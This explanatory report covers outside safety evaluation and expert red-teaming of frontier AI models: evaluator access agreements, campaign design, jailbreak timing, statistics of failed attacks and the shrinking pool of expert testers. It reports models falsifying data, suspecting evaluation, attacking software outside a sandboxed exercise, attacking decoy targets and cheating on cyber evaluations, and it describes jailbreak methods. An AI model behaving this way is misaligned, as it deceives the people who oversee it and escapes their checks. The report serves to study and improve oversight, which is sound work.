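METR followed in October with a team of six and employee-level access. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security specialist quoted by Global Security Mag, argued that six people cannot audit a frontier developer because they would spend most of their capacity keeping up with the documents employees produce. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomed the arrangement as the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Both points are reasonable, since six people can find serious problems, but only in the parts of the company they have time to examine.

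In an earlier, unpaid review of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5, METR examined whether the model could accelerate AI research. METR's summary included no assessment of whether the model follows its intended goals and limits, but a reader who knew only that METR had evaluated the model could easily assume that it had checked much more. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text.

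#### Four organisations at OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026. It said the work supported its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The company was also under legal pressure, as California sued it that week, alleging 80 incidents of "loss of control", including the one at Hugging Face.

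Apollo's published terms are the most detailed. According to the announcement quoted in thezvi, a newsletter by Zvi Mowshowitz, six Apollo researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' controls, whether tests can provoke this behaviour, whether it has occurred during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

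OpenAI will give Apollo training data, records and partly trained versions of selected models. UA.News reports in *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* that OpenAI may withhold information because of security or intellectual property concerns or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. Apollo will publish two reports, from which OpenAI can redact confidential material, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect those conclusions.

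A stricter rule applies to conversations with staff, which Apollo cannot publish information from unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. If Apollo cannot verify an employee's warning independently, the public might therefore learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

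The remaining agreements are narrower:

- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures the company's own tests may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges that this is less than METR proposed. They have not yet agreed the scope of a further assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks checking the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Both sides intend a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include how test results inform decisions to release a model.
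- **Goodfire** will study the internal workings of models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

All four projects concern whether models behave as intended and whether OpenAI would notice if they did not. AI researchers can investigate these questions. None of the projects examines whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work, so OpenAI will still need virologists to judge that.

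#### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages.

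Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's researchers, the researchers must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx argued that employees tell outsiders what they have missed. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to "quietly walk back". His dismissal gives him a reason to be critical, but he also knew the subject well because he had been OpenAI's technical contact for two evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack.

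OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and they have a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally. AI companies are also cautious because they worry that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals.

That may justify the limits, but it does not make the access employee-like. An employee can normally read company messages and talk to a colleague without first getting the company to approve that colleague. OpenAI has not yet kept the promise in the ordinary sense of the words. It has, however, given credible outsiders access to material that few of them could see before, and no law required it to.

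### What happens when a test goes badly?

Voluntary testing matters most when a result gives the developer a reason not to release a model. OpenAI shelved the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). This is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up a launch because of its own tests.

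The case is weaker evidence that testing constrains developers in general. OpenAI made its decision about two months after the Hugging Face attack, when another failure would have been unusually damaging. The tests were internal, so the case does not show that outside experts could have stopped the release. OpenAI also remained free to decide how bad a result had to be to prevent a release, and the public cannot tell how many models companies have released despite worrying findings.

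Anthropic's change of policy shows how easily a developer can weaken its commitment to act on test results. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

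A serious argument for this is that a careful company that stops alone may only let a less careful one overtake it, which would make the world no safer. But the same test result could now lead to a pause one year and continued development the next, depending on how well a rival was doing. Anthropic withdrew the pledge for close races, when it was most likely to matter and a company would lose the most by stopping.

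SB 53 was already in force in California when Anthropic made the change. The law can hold a developer to its published framework, but it does not stop the developer from publishing a weaker one.

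## How does an expert red-teaming campaign work, and what can its findings show?

Developers design most of their own expert red-teaming campaigns. In each, the developer gives selected people a particular version of a model, asks them to look for particular dangers, and uses their reports to make fixes and design further tests. When a campaign finds nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on who did the testing, how long they spent and what access they had. Developers often omit some of these details from their published results.

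### Planning the campaign

In OpenAI's 2024 white paper, Ahmad and colleagues start with threat modelling, which means working out what could go wrong, who might cause it and which dangers to prioritise. Ideally, each area of testing begins with a hypothesis about what the risk is, whom it would harm and who or what would cause it. For example, a developer might suspect that its model could talk a beginner through a purification that normally needs a trained chemist.

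For the natural sciences, they suggest asking whether the model changes the risk by making work faster, cheaper, more accurate or less dependent on expertise, and where its limitations could endanger people who rely on it. Bad advice about laboratory safety therefore counts as a finding even when the user means no harm.

The developer's staff usually choose the first areas to test, because they know how they built the model and have seen its early results. They consider where the model has probably gained abilities, where earlier models broke company policy and how people are likely to use the product. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized natural science, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. For DALL-E 3, the company was more concerned with misleading pictures and bias. Outside experts can then narrow or widen the list.

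Experts now also help with threat modelling. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the company's most capable broad release as of September 2026, when the model came out. For biological and chemical misuse, OpenAI wrote three scenarios, each with a different pathogen and kind of attacker, and asked trusted outsiders to comment on them. It keeps the scenarios private because they may be information hazards. OpenAI also held a two-day workshop with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders to prepare for more dangerous models.

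Organisers choose testers according to the threats they want to examine. Ahmad and colleagues suggest varying testers' professions, ages, locations and languages as well as their technical knowledge. Anthropic often works with specialist organisations, and has worked with Thorn on child safety, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue on elections, and the Global Project Against Hate and Extremism on radicalisation. In Singapore, it worked with two partners, one of them a government agency, to test models in English, Tamil, Mandarin and Malay.

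Testing can harm the testers, who have to think like attackers and read disturbing material. Ahmad and colleagues recommend informed consent, fair pay and mental health support. They also worry that early access gives testers an unfair advantage in their own research or business, but offer no specific remedy.

### From instructions to a written finding

The instructions describe what the model can do, which safeguards it has, which risks matter most and how to record findings. A developer lets testers explore freely when it doesn't yet know what to worry about, but gives them set topics and a set report format when it has a specific threat in mind.

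The interface also affects what testers find. Direct access to the model lets them send many prompts with a script. The ordinary product shows them what customers see, and a specialised testing screen can display several answers side by side. According to Ahmad and colleagues, a chat window encourages exploration, while a data-labelling screen steers people into specific tasks and produces more orderly data. A developer looking for unexpected problems should probably accept less orderly data.

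For each finding, the tester typically records the prompt and answer, or the whole conversation, along with the type of risk and a severity rating. The tester may also explain the rating, and expertise matters most in this explanation. For example, a chemist might mark an answer "low risk" because the product would dissolve during the last step, a reason the developer could not learn from the rating alone.

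OpenAI's staff then decide whether an existing company policy covers each example and, if so, whether the answer breaks it. If no policy applies, they may write one or change how they want the model to behave. Testers and developers can disagree about what is acceptable, as Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge, but the developer decides whether an example counts as a failure.

### What each version of the model reveals

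Ahmad and colleagues describe four levels of access, from an early snapshot to the product on sale. To see why the choice matters, suppose again that a developer treats the harmless purification of benzoic acid as dangerous and asks a chemist to test its model.

Testing an early snapshot without safeguards gives the chemist a first look at what the model can do, in time for the developer to act on it. But a model that has only learned to predict text is awkward to use. If she asks how to purify benzoic acid, it might continue with more exam questions instead of answering, so she could easily underestimate it. The developer may also have to do extra technical work to run it for her.

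**A version with some safeguards** answers questions properly but refuses some. The chemist can test the refusals and judge the chemistry in any answer that gets through. This version still lacks the filters that will surround the finished model, so a jailbreak that works here might not work on the product.

An expert may test a version with safeguards both in the model and around it, where a separate filter might stop an answer before she sees it. This version is close to the finished product, but the developer may not have switched on the systems that detect and punish misuse. If those systems are off, her tests can't show whether the company would notice repeated attempts.

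With **the released product**, she can test everything together, including any action against her account. But the public has the model too, so others may already be using anything she finds.

A jailbreak of an early version therefore doesn't prove that customers can jailbreak the released product. The developer also learns little from strong safeguards on the released product about what someone who stole the model could get from it.

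Developers now give some experts helpful-only models, which are easier to use than an early snapshot and so make up for its main weakness. But Anthropic found that its helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1, a 2026 model, still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of harmful or potentially harmful biology tasks. Anthropic did not think this changed its conclusions.

Testers may also get access to several versions of the model during a campaign, according to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024). If the chemist tries the same jailbreak on each version, the developer can see which added safeguard stopped it.

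### Turning a finding into a repeatable test

Human testers are expensive, and a model may change soon after they test it. Developers therefore try to turn the testers' findings into tests they can rerun without the testers.

Testers who explored OpenAI's DALL-E 3 freely found gaps in its handling of misleading images, sexually explicit images and images of self-harm. OpenAI picked some of these areas and had GPT-4 write many more prompts, using the testers' prompts as examples.

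In DALL-E 3, a language model turns the user's words into a prompt for the image generator, so it can refuse a harmful request or remove the harmful part before any image is made. OpenAI ran the larger set of prompts through this language model and used GPT-4 to check whether it had refused or sufficiently rewritten each prompt that broke the rules. OpenAI could then repeat the test on a new version of the system much faster and more cheaply than people could.

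After testers heard GPT-4o imitate a user's voice, OpenAI had to define the correct behaviour before it could test for the problem. It decided that the model should use only the voices OpenAI had set in advance, then built tests to detect departures from them. Because the testers' recordings contained many voices and accents, OpenAI also used them to help build tests of the model's abilities and refusals with different speakers.

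Anthropic describes a similar loop for national security and election risks. Experts describe the threat clearly, then improvise tests of the model. As they learn what matters, they make their methods more consistent and adjust their prompts to draw out the harmful behaviour more effectively. A language model then generates more prompts like these.

The loop extends the experts' work but doesn't replace their original judgement. If they misunderstood the threat, the variations would repeat the mistake. A test made from old attacks also becomes a poor basis for comparing models, as the Astra card shows. OpenAI used AI attackers to write prompts designed to defeat earlier GPT models. In the set covering high-risk biology, Astra refused 97.3% of the prompts, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 5.8%.

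OpenAI says the older models' low scores are unsurprising because the attackers designed the prompts to beat such models. Astra is probably harder to attack, but the gap in scores may exaggerate the difference. OpenAI reduced a related problem by taking half the prompts from an attacker it had not used to generate Astra's training data.

### Recent campaigns

Developers' accounts of four exercises from 2025 and 2026 vary widely in what they disclose.

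| Exercise | Experts and time | Access | Missing from the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology panel for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, 2025 | Subject experts | Helpful-only model | Number of experts, hours, scores |
| Weapons red teaming of Claude Mythos 5.1, 2026 | Specialists in chemical and biological defence, virology and biosecurity | Mostly an earlier helpful-only version, with web search and research tools | Total number of experts, hours |
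| Crop disease exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1, 2026 | Five biologists with doctorate-level expertise, paired with AI specialists, for 16 hours | Mostly the same earlier version | Any comparison team without the model |
| Jailbreak testing of GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Four private organisations | Guarded model, with feedback on what blocked each attack | Names, number and background of testers, hours, attempts |

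#### OpenAI in 2025

The biology panel described earlier checked OpenAI's claims about how much its models could help a novice. In a survey, the experts noted where the model gave real help with a specific step and where it gave only a summary. OpenAI used their answers in its overall assessment before release and reported the exercise in both models' system cards. Its later post on external testing describes the method but not the scores, so readers of the post cannot tell whether the experts agreed with the company's claims.

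OpenAI was more open about how outside advice changed its work on gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain. It had trained the model for harmful uses to estimate the worst that a malicious user could do. Few outsiders have the equipment and skills to repeat that work, so OpenAI instead asked outside reviewers to examine its methods and results over several weeks. It changed its procedure in response, recorded which recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected others. This was a review of experiments rather than red teaming, but red-teaming reports could include the same kind of record.

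#### Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model with two sets of safeguards. The general public gets Fable, while vetted users can apply for the less restricted Mythos. Anthropic asked specialists to develop catastrophic chemical and biological scenarios with the model, then rate its help from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means the model gave them nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search, 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time, and 4 means it offers rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. The specialists rated each scenario's feasibility separately, from 0 to 3.

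The biologists' median score for the model's help was 2. Those who had also tested the previous model, Mythos 5, rated the new one the same or lower. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, roughly a 3, but a third chemist gave it 0. Replacing one member of such a small group could change the result considerably. Anthropic plots each rating on a chart but doesn't state in the text how many experts were on the whole panel or how many hours they worked.

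Reviewers found the model strong at planning and summarising research. It also produced overoptimistic plans, calculations wrong by a factor of ten or more, and figures that turned out to be guesses. It readily revised its plans when challenged, and users who knew how to challenge it caught more of these errors, while others carried them into later work. An expert who corrects the model as she works may therefore get a better plan from it than a beginner could.

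Frontier Design Group organised the crop disease exercise to test whether the model could help ordinary biologists perform as well as leading specialists.

 

Five teams each had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop fungus. Two teams included plant disease specialists, and three had general microbiologists.

The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but five teams are too few to measure a small difference. The graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Specialists still noticed technical problems that the model had missed, such as a trade-off between several resistance genes. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but that is only their opinion, since Anthropic describes no team that tried it without one.

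Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. It cited the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only someone with considerable expertise would catch. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, observes that this conclusion depends mostly on what people found in red teaming. The number of experts and the time they spent are therefore important omissions from the public evidence.

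Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. The company says it is working on the model's poor scientific calibration, but does not attribute any particular change in the safeguards to the experts.

#### OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra

The four organisations that tried to jailbreak Astra had tested OpenAI's models before. They combined human expertise with automated methods. Unlike ordinary users, they could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attack. OpenAI judged a jailbreak's severity first by how much forbidden help it unlocked, then by whether the model still performed well, since a jailbreak that ruins the answers is of little use to an attacker. None of the four found a jailbreak that met these criteria.

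OpenAI's internal red teaming did find new jailbreaks that produced help with developing software attacks, and the company added protections against them. Its internal testers had advantages, since they could often read the model's private reasoning and the internal rules for its safeguards, and one part of their automated testing used an estimated 200,000 hours of processor time. They may also have counted less severe jailbreaks as findings. Still, the difference in results shows that a reader can conclude little from "four organisations found nothing" without knowing how hard they tried.

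### What does a successful attack prove?

A successful attack proves that the model can fail under the conditions of the test, though experts may still have to establish what those conditions were. In one exercise, OpenAI asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a web browser. OpenAI's security experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not give the model any ideas.

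After 29 hours Astra had a working attack. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. OpenAI asked the model to adapt its attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. Without the experts' check, OpenAI might have reported that the attack worked on the public version when it had only worked on a less protected copy.

Experts can also have doubts about a response that scores well. OpenAI reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, gave a difficult biosecurity task to a version of Astra that lacked the usual refusals. One response was the first SecureBio had seen earn full marks on both grading criteria. But its expert reviewers had doubts about the response's efficiency and reliability, so SecureBio was uncertain whether the plan would work in practice.

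### What do 300 failed attacks prove?

Suppose testers attack a model 300 times and never get harmful help. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and no attempt affects another, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^300. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the testers can put a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the success rate. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 failed attempts.

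Even with a bound of 1% per attempt, an attacker who keeps trying may be likely to succeed. If each attempt had a 1% chance, an attacker who made 300 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A patient attacker could make that many unless the developer noticed and closed the account.

A small test can easily miss a rare failure. In a simulated research task run by Apollo Research, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. If that was its true rate, 300 runs would have had about a 60% chance of showing no falsification. Apollo had three days for its tests, and Astra often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in an evaluation. For both reasons, Apollo thought that low rates of bad behaviour were not substantial evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere.

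The calculation also assumes that the attempts are a random sample of the attacks the model will face. Attackers don't choose at random, because they learn from each refusal, copy methods that worked on other models and share what they find. A jailbreak might work nearly every time but be so unusual that random testing would almost never find it, and the 1% bound wouldn't apply to an attacker who knew it.

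A small change in the test conditions can change how often a behaviour appears. The UK AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises to see whether it would attack software projects outside the exercise. Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. A tester who used only the clearer instructions would have formed a much better impression of the model.

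A tester's attempts are also not usually independent. Suppose the 300 attempts consist of ten small variations on each of 30 ideas. If the variations on an idea tend to succeed or fail together, the tester has effectively made closer to 30 attempts, and the bound rises to about 10%. The crowdworkers who reused a template in Anthropic's 2022 study worked roughly this way.

If a skilled tester fails to break a model in 300 attempts, that should be more reassuring than 300 random prompts failing to break it, because she aims at likely weak points. No standard formula puts a percentage on the difference her skill makes, so readers need to know who she was and how long she worked.

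Graders must also recognise harmful answers. If they notice only half of them, the bound doubles to about 2%. Missed answers may become a bigger problem, because OpenAI expects people to need more knowledge to judge the answers of more capable models.

### Is red teaming security theatre?

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (January 2024), Michael Feffer and colleagues compared industry exercises and published research. They found large differences in what was tested, who did the work and which decisions followed, and the purpose was often vague. They accepted that companies might use red teaming effectively in private, but argued that presenting it as a cure for every risk came close to security theatre, meaning precautions that look impressive but provide little protection.

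Ahmad and colleagues largely accepted the point later that year. They cited the paper when they wrote that red teaming alone is "not a panacea", and thanked Feffer for his advice. They thought red teaming also needed thresholds set by people outside the company and a way to hold someone accountable for acting on the findings.

Developers have met only part of that standard. For its newest tests of whether Astra could help design dangerous biology, OpenAI set provisional thresholds itself, after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. Europe's Code of Practice now asks its signatories to use qualified testers and outside evaluators, with the exceptions described earlier.

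It is fair to judge OpenAI's Astra report by the company's own advice on disclosure. Ahmad and colleagues suggested that developers might publish which versions people tested, what they tested for, their backgrounds and which examples influenced decisions. For the four jailbreak organisations, OpenAI explains the access and the criteria but doesn't give the testers' backgrounds, any examples or the amount of effort. The criticism that red teaming is security theatre seems wrong for campaigns like DALL-E 3's, where the findings led to new tests. It is stronger when a developer asks readers to be reassured by an unsuccessful search that they cannot assess.

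CSET also reasonably objects that people treat red teaming as a measurement. A team might find ten jailbreaks because the model is weak or because the team is talented. Developers respond by using people to discover problems and repeatable tests to track them, as OpenAI did with DALL-E 3. Since then, Anthropic has published the scale its experts use, and OpenAI has described how it grades how severe a jailbreak is.

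OpenAI has also become more explicit about the limits of tests that find nothing. It planted decoy targets in some very difficult hacking tasks to see whether Astra would cheat by attacking them. Astra never did, while GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of cases at its highest reasoning setting. OpenAI warned that even a rate of zero was limited evidence about other tasks, because the test used only two decoys in unusual conditions. These changes make the results easier to interpret, but an expert's rating still doesn't measure risk directly.

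The lack of common standards makes it hard to compare developers. Anthropic said in 2024 that companies used different methods to test for the same threat, and applied even the same method differently. Since then, some developers have adopted the same tests, including a set of virology questions from SecureBio, but their scores still may not be comparable.

OpenAI reports that Astra scored 55.8% on these questions, or 63.1% if every refusal counts as a correct answer. SecureBio tested a pre-release version, left out the questions it refused and got 57.8%. Anthropic reports 58% for Mythos 5.1, so which company's model scores higher depends on how one treats refusals. When Anthropic updated its version of the test, Claude Opus 5 went from scoring higher than Mythos 5 to scoring lower, though Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful.

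## Why do better models need more expert testers?

Better models need testers who know more and have more time. Ahmad and colleagues predicted both needs in OpenAI's 2024 white paper, under the label "Increase in human sophistication". They wrote that as models reason better about difficult subjects, people will need to know more to judge how risky an answer is. They added that testers may also have to work harder to jailbreak models as the models resist attacks better. They made these predictions in two sentences and gave no supporting data.

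Testers' lack of knowledge is harder to fix than their lack of time. A developer can pay its current testers to work more hours, but extra hours don't help a tester who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

### Mistakes become harder to see

The purification of benzoic acid described earlier had three mistakes that a student manual would correct. Suppose a better model writes a procedure that avoids all three. It uses little water, cools the flask slowly and rinses the crystals with ice-cold water, but then dries them overnight in an oven at 110 °C. A careful generalist might look up the melting point, about 122 °C, and approve. But benzoic acid sublimes, turning from solid to vapour without melting, so some of the product would be lost. A chemist who had dried it before would probably notice the mistake.

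As models improve, subtle mistakes can make up a larger share of those that remain. Suppose that 60 of a weak model's 100 answers contain obvious mistakes, 10 contain subtle ones and 30 are right. A generalist who sees only obvious mistakes catches 60 of the 70 bad answers, or 86%. Now suppose a better model gives 5 answers with obvious mistakes, 15 with subtle ones and 80 that are right. The same generalist catches only 5 of the 20 bad answers, or 25%.

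The same difficulty arises with laboratory protocols, which are step-by-step instructions for experiments. AISI graded models' biology protocols on a 10-point scale for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. A score below five meant that at least one essential component was missing. A protocol with a missing component can be as fluent and detailed as a complete one, so AISI had some of the protocols tried in a laboratory to check the scores. A reader who can't spot a missing component also can't tell when a protocol is complete and therefore more dangerous.

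### Safeguards take longer to defeat

Newer models can take experts much longer to break. AISI tested two leading models, released six months apart, for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests. Using requests about biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to break the older model and more than seven hours to break the newer one, about 40 times as long. The older model had a publicly known weakness, but breaking the newer one required a new attack. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack.

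In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his AISI team's work, Davies (2025) says that two models are too few to establish a trend and that attack time is a "pretty rough metric". His team had still broken every model it had tried.

Models don't become much harder to jailbreak just by becoming more capable. In data from a public attack competition, AISI found that scores on a science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). A more capable model may be easier to attack if it can process a language that a weaker monitoring program cannot. Davies attributes most of the improvement in resistance to companies' investment in defences, such as separate programs that look for harmful exchanges.

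Testers need more time mainly where companies have chosen to spend more on protection. Davies's team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harmful requests. Some of the latest models from different companies took about 30 minutes to jailbreak, and others took about five hours.

Cyber safeguards can now take hours to defeat as well. OpenAI reports in the system card for GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the model's cyber safeguards. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but AISI could not check whether the final version worked because of a configuration problem in the version it was given. Experts need to test the safeguards again after each repair, so the first six hours are only part of the time required.

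A seven-hour test fits within a normal working day, but the total time grows when a developer wants many such tests. Testing fifty combinations of model version and harmful topic would take a little over eight hours at 10 minutes each, but 350 hours, or nearly nine working weeks, at seven hours each.

Most of those hours require skill at attacking AI systems, which a virologist may not have. In some of the biological safeguard tests for GPT-5.5, red teamers used scoring guides developed by experts. A virologist can write such a guide once and leave the attacks to somebody else, as long as the guide covers the answers that the attacks produce.

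### Answer keys run out

People without specialist knowledge can use a test's answer key to score a model, because a specialist has already decided which answers are correct. The key stops being useful once models get nearly everything right or have seen the answers in training.

Both problems arose when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The company worried that test material might have leaked into the training data, so it built a replacement from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra also found and used two flaws that no answer key could have listed, because nobody had publicly reported them.

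Answer keys also contain mistakes. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, have errors. Suppose the key gives the wrong answer to every faulty question, and the model is as likely to know the right answer to those questions as to any others. If the model knows half the answers, only about 6% of its answers marked wrong are actually right. If it knows 95%, more than half are. Somebody then has to decide whether the model or the question writer was right, and on a hard question that person may need to know more than the writer did.

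Developers can make new tests from problems their own staff have solved. OpenAI has a set of 20 from its research and engineering work, each of which took a team more than a day. The best of the three models compared in the GPT-5.5 system card solved only 5.8% of them, so the set was still useful. But OpenAI can add to it only as fast as its staff run into such problems and solve them.

### Testers have to follow days of work

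A tester who gives a whole project to an AI agent, a model that carries out many steps with software tools, may have to review everything it did. Asking for a procedure may produce only a page or two to read. One of AISI's simulated attacks on a company network has 32 steps and would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 completed it in one of 10 attempts. A program can count the successes, but a person has to study the records to learn why the other nine attempts failed.

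Evaluators may need to check an agent's successes just as carefully, because the agent may have cheated. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It has since released Transect, a free tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work, choose which parts to examine closely and check their interpretation against the record.

The records are likely to get longer. AISI measures hacking tasks by how long they would take a human expert. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of task models could complete alone had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. The change raises the implied growth over a year from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. Two newer models substantially exceeded both trends, though AISI didn't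 know whether they marked a new one. Review time may grow more slowly than task length, because a tester can skip routine steps if she knows which ones they are.

Comparing a model with people also becomes expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour to do its test tasks so that it can measure how long the tasks take them. Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and that many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it. He notes that people may disagree about whether a long project was done well even after it is finished.

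METR already has too few hard tasks to measure the best models precisely. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, an early 2026 model, ranged from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task might have changed the central estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

### How quickly could the pool shrink?

A developer can split a long record among several readers, but hiring more specialists at random won't help much if a test requires more knowledge than most of them have.

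Suppose a field has 10,000 specialists whose skill follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, and a test needs someone more than *k* standard deviations above the field's average. A standard deviation measures how much skill varies, and about two-thirds of specialists fall within one standard deviation of the average. The number who qualify is 10,000 × (1 − Φ(*k*)), where Φ(*k*) is the share of specialists below that level.

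| Skill required | Specialists who qualify | Reduction from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Above average | 5,000 | |
| More than 1 standard deviation above | 1,587 | About 3 times |
| More than 2 above | 228 | About 7 times |
| More than 3 above | 13 or 14 | About 17 times |
| More than 4 above | Probably none (0.3 on average) | About 43 times |

Raising the required skill from two standard deviations above average to three leaves roughly one qualified specialist for every 17 there were before. Raising it from the average to one standard deviation above would leave nearly one in three. The proportion falls faster at higher skill levels because the height of the normal curve at *k* standard deviations above average is proportional to e^(−*k*²/2), which shrinks by a larger factor with each step. A small improvement in models could therefore cause a severe shortage of testers if the test already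 needed people near the top of their field.

This depends on how much more expertise testers need. Ahmad and colleagues predicted that the requirement would rise but didn't estimate by how much, and a new generation of models might raise it by 0.1 standard deviations or by 2.

Skill may also not follow a bell curve. In some fields a few people may be far better than the rest, so the number of people falls more slowly at high skill levels. If the number of people above a given level were inversely proportional to the square of that level, raising the requirement from two units to three would shrink the pool by a factor of only (3/2)², or 2.25. The distribution among specialists is also probably lopsided, because degrees and job interviews have already screened out many weaker candidates.

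Treating skill as a single quantity is a more serious simplification. A chemist of average ability who has often dried benzoic acid would catch the oven mistake that a brilliant theorist might miss. For that test, the developer needs to know how many people have done the procedure, which the curve doesn't show. A team may also have all the necessary knowledge even if no single member does. The calculation is most useful for tests that need unusual depth in one subject, where combining several shallower experts would not be enough.

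### Is checking easier than producing?

A sudoku that takes an hour to solve takes a minute to check. If judging a model's work were always like this, testers could know much less than the model and still do their job.

In some tests, a tester can check a model's work without being able to do it herself. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside assessment of the model's hacking ability, Astra found an unknown flaw in a widely used database system and built a working attack. Testers reproduced the flaw in several versions of the software, including the latest. Checking a result like this takes some technical skill, because the tester has to set up the database and see whether the attack works.

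The objection holds when a correct result is easy to recognise and testers can safely try it out, as in many hacking exercises, programming tasks with good automatic tests, and mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Even then, someone may have to judge what the result means. Astra's browser attack, described earlier, worked when OpenAI ran it, but it took experts to notice that the browser lacked some of its usual protections.

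In biology and chemistry, checking a model's answer may require doing the experiment. A chemist could follow the model's instructions for purifying benzoic acid, weigh the crystals and measure their melting point. But nobody should test instructions for a weapon by making it, so experts have to judge most of the answer by reading it. They need to know enough to predict what would happen if someone followed the instructions.

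### Who can judge help for a novice?

Many developers worry most about a model that helps a beginner do something that used to require training. Someone who supervises 30 students a term in a teaching laboratory may know better than a famous chemist where beginners get stuck, and so be a better judge of whether a model gives that kind of help.

Testers can also measure how much a model helps by giving it to beginners. In one of AISI's studies, people without a scientific background wrote protocols for a virology procedure. Those with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) compared with those who had only the internet. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the group with models would have. Someone still had to judge which protocols were feasible,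 but an experienced practitioner may be able to do that for an established procedure.

This objection therefore holds for tests of whether a model helps novices with known procedures, but it is much weaker when the potential attacker is already skilled. To judge whether a model would help a professional attacker, a tester has to know what professionals can do without it. OpenAI reports that Irregular saw GPT-5.5 complete some hacking tasks that required niche knowledge most expert operators would lack. An average professional might have been able to confirm that those attacks worked, but could easily have misjudged how much they would add to a specialist's abilities.

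### Can training enlarge the pool?

Training can change both the size of the pool and its average skill. In the bell-curve example, 13 or 14 of the 10,000 specialists were more than three standard deviations above the average. Doubling the field to 20,000 people with the same distribution of skill would put 27 above that threshold. Raising the skill of the original 10,000 by half a standard deviation would put about 62 above it. An improvement of that size, if it were possible, would help more than doubling the number of specialists.

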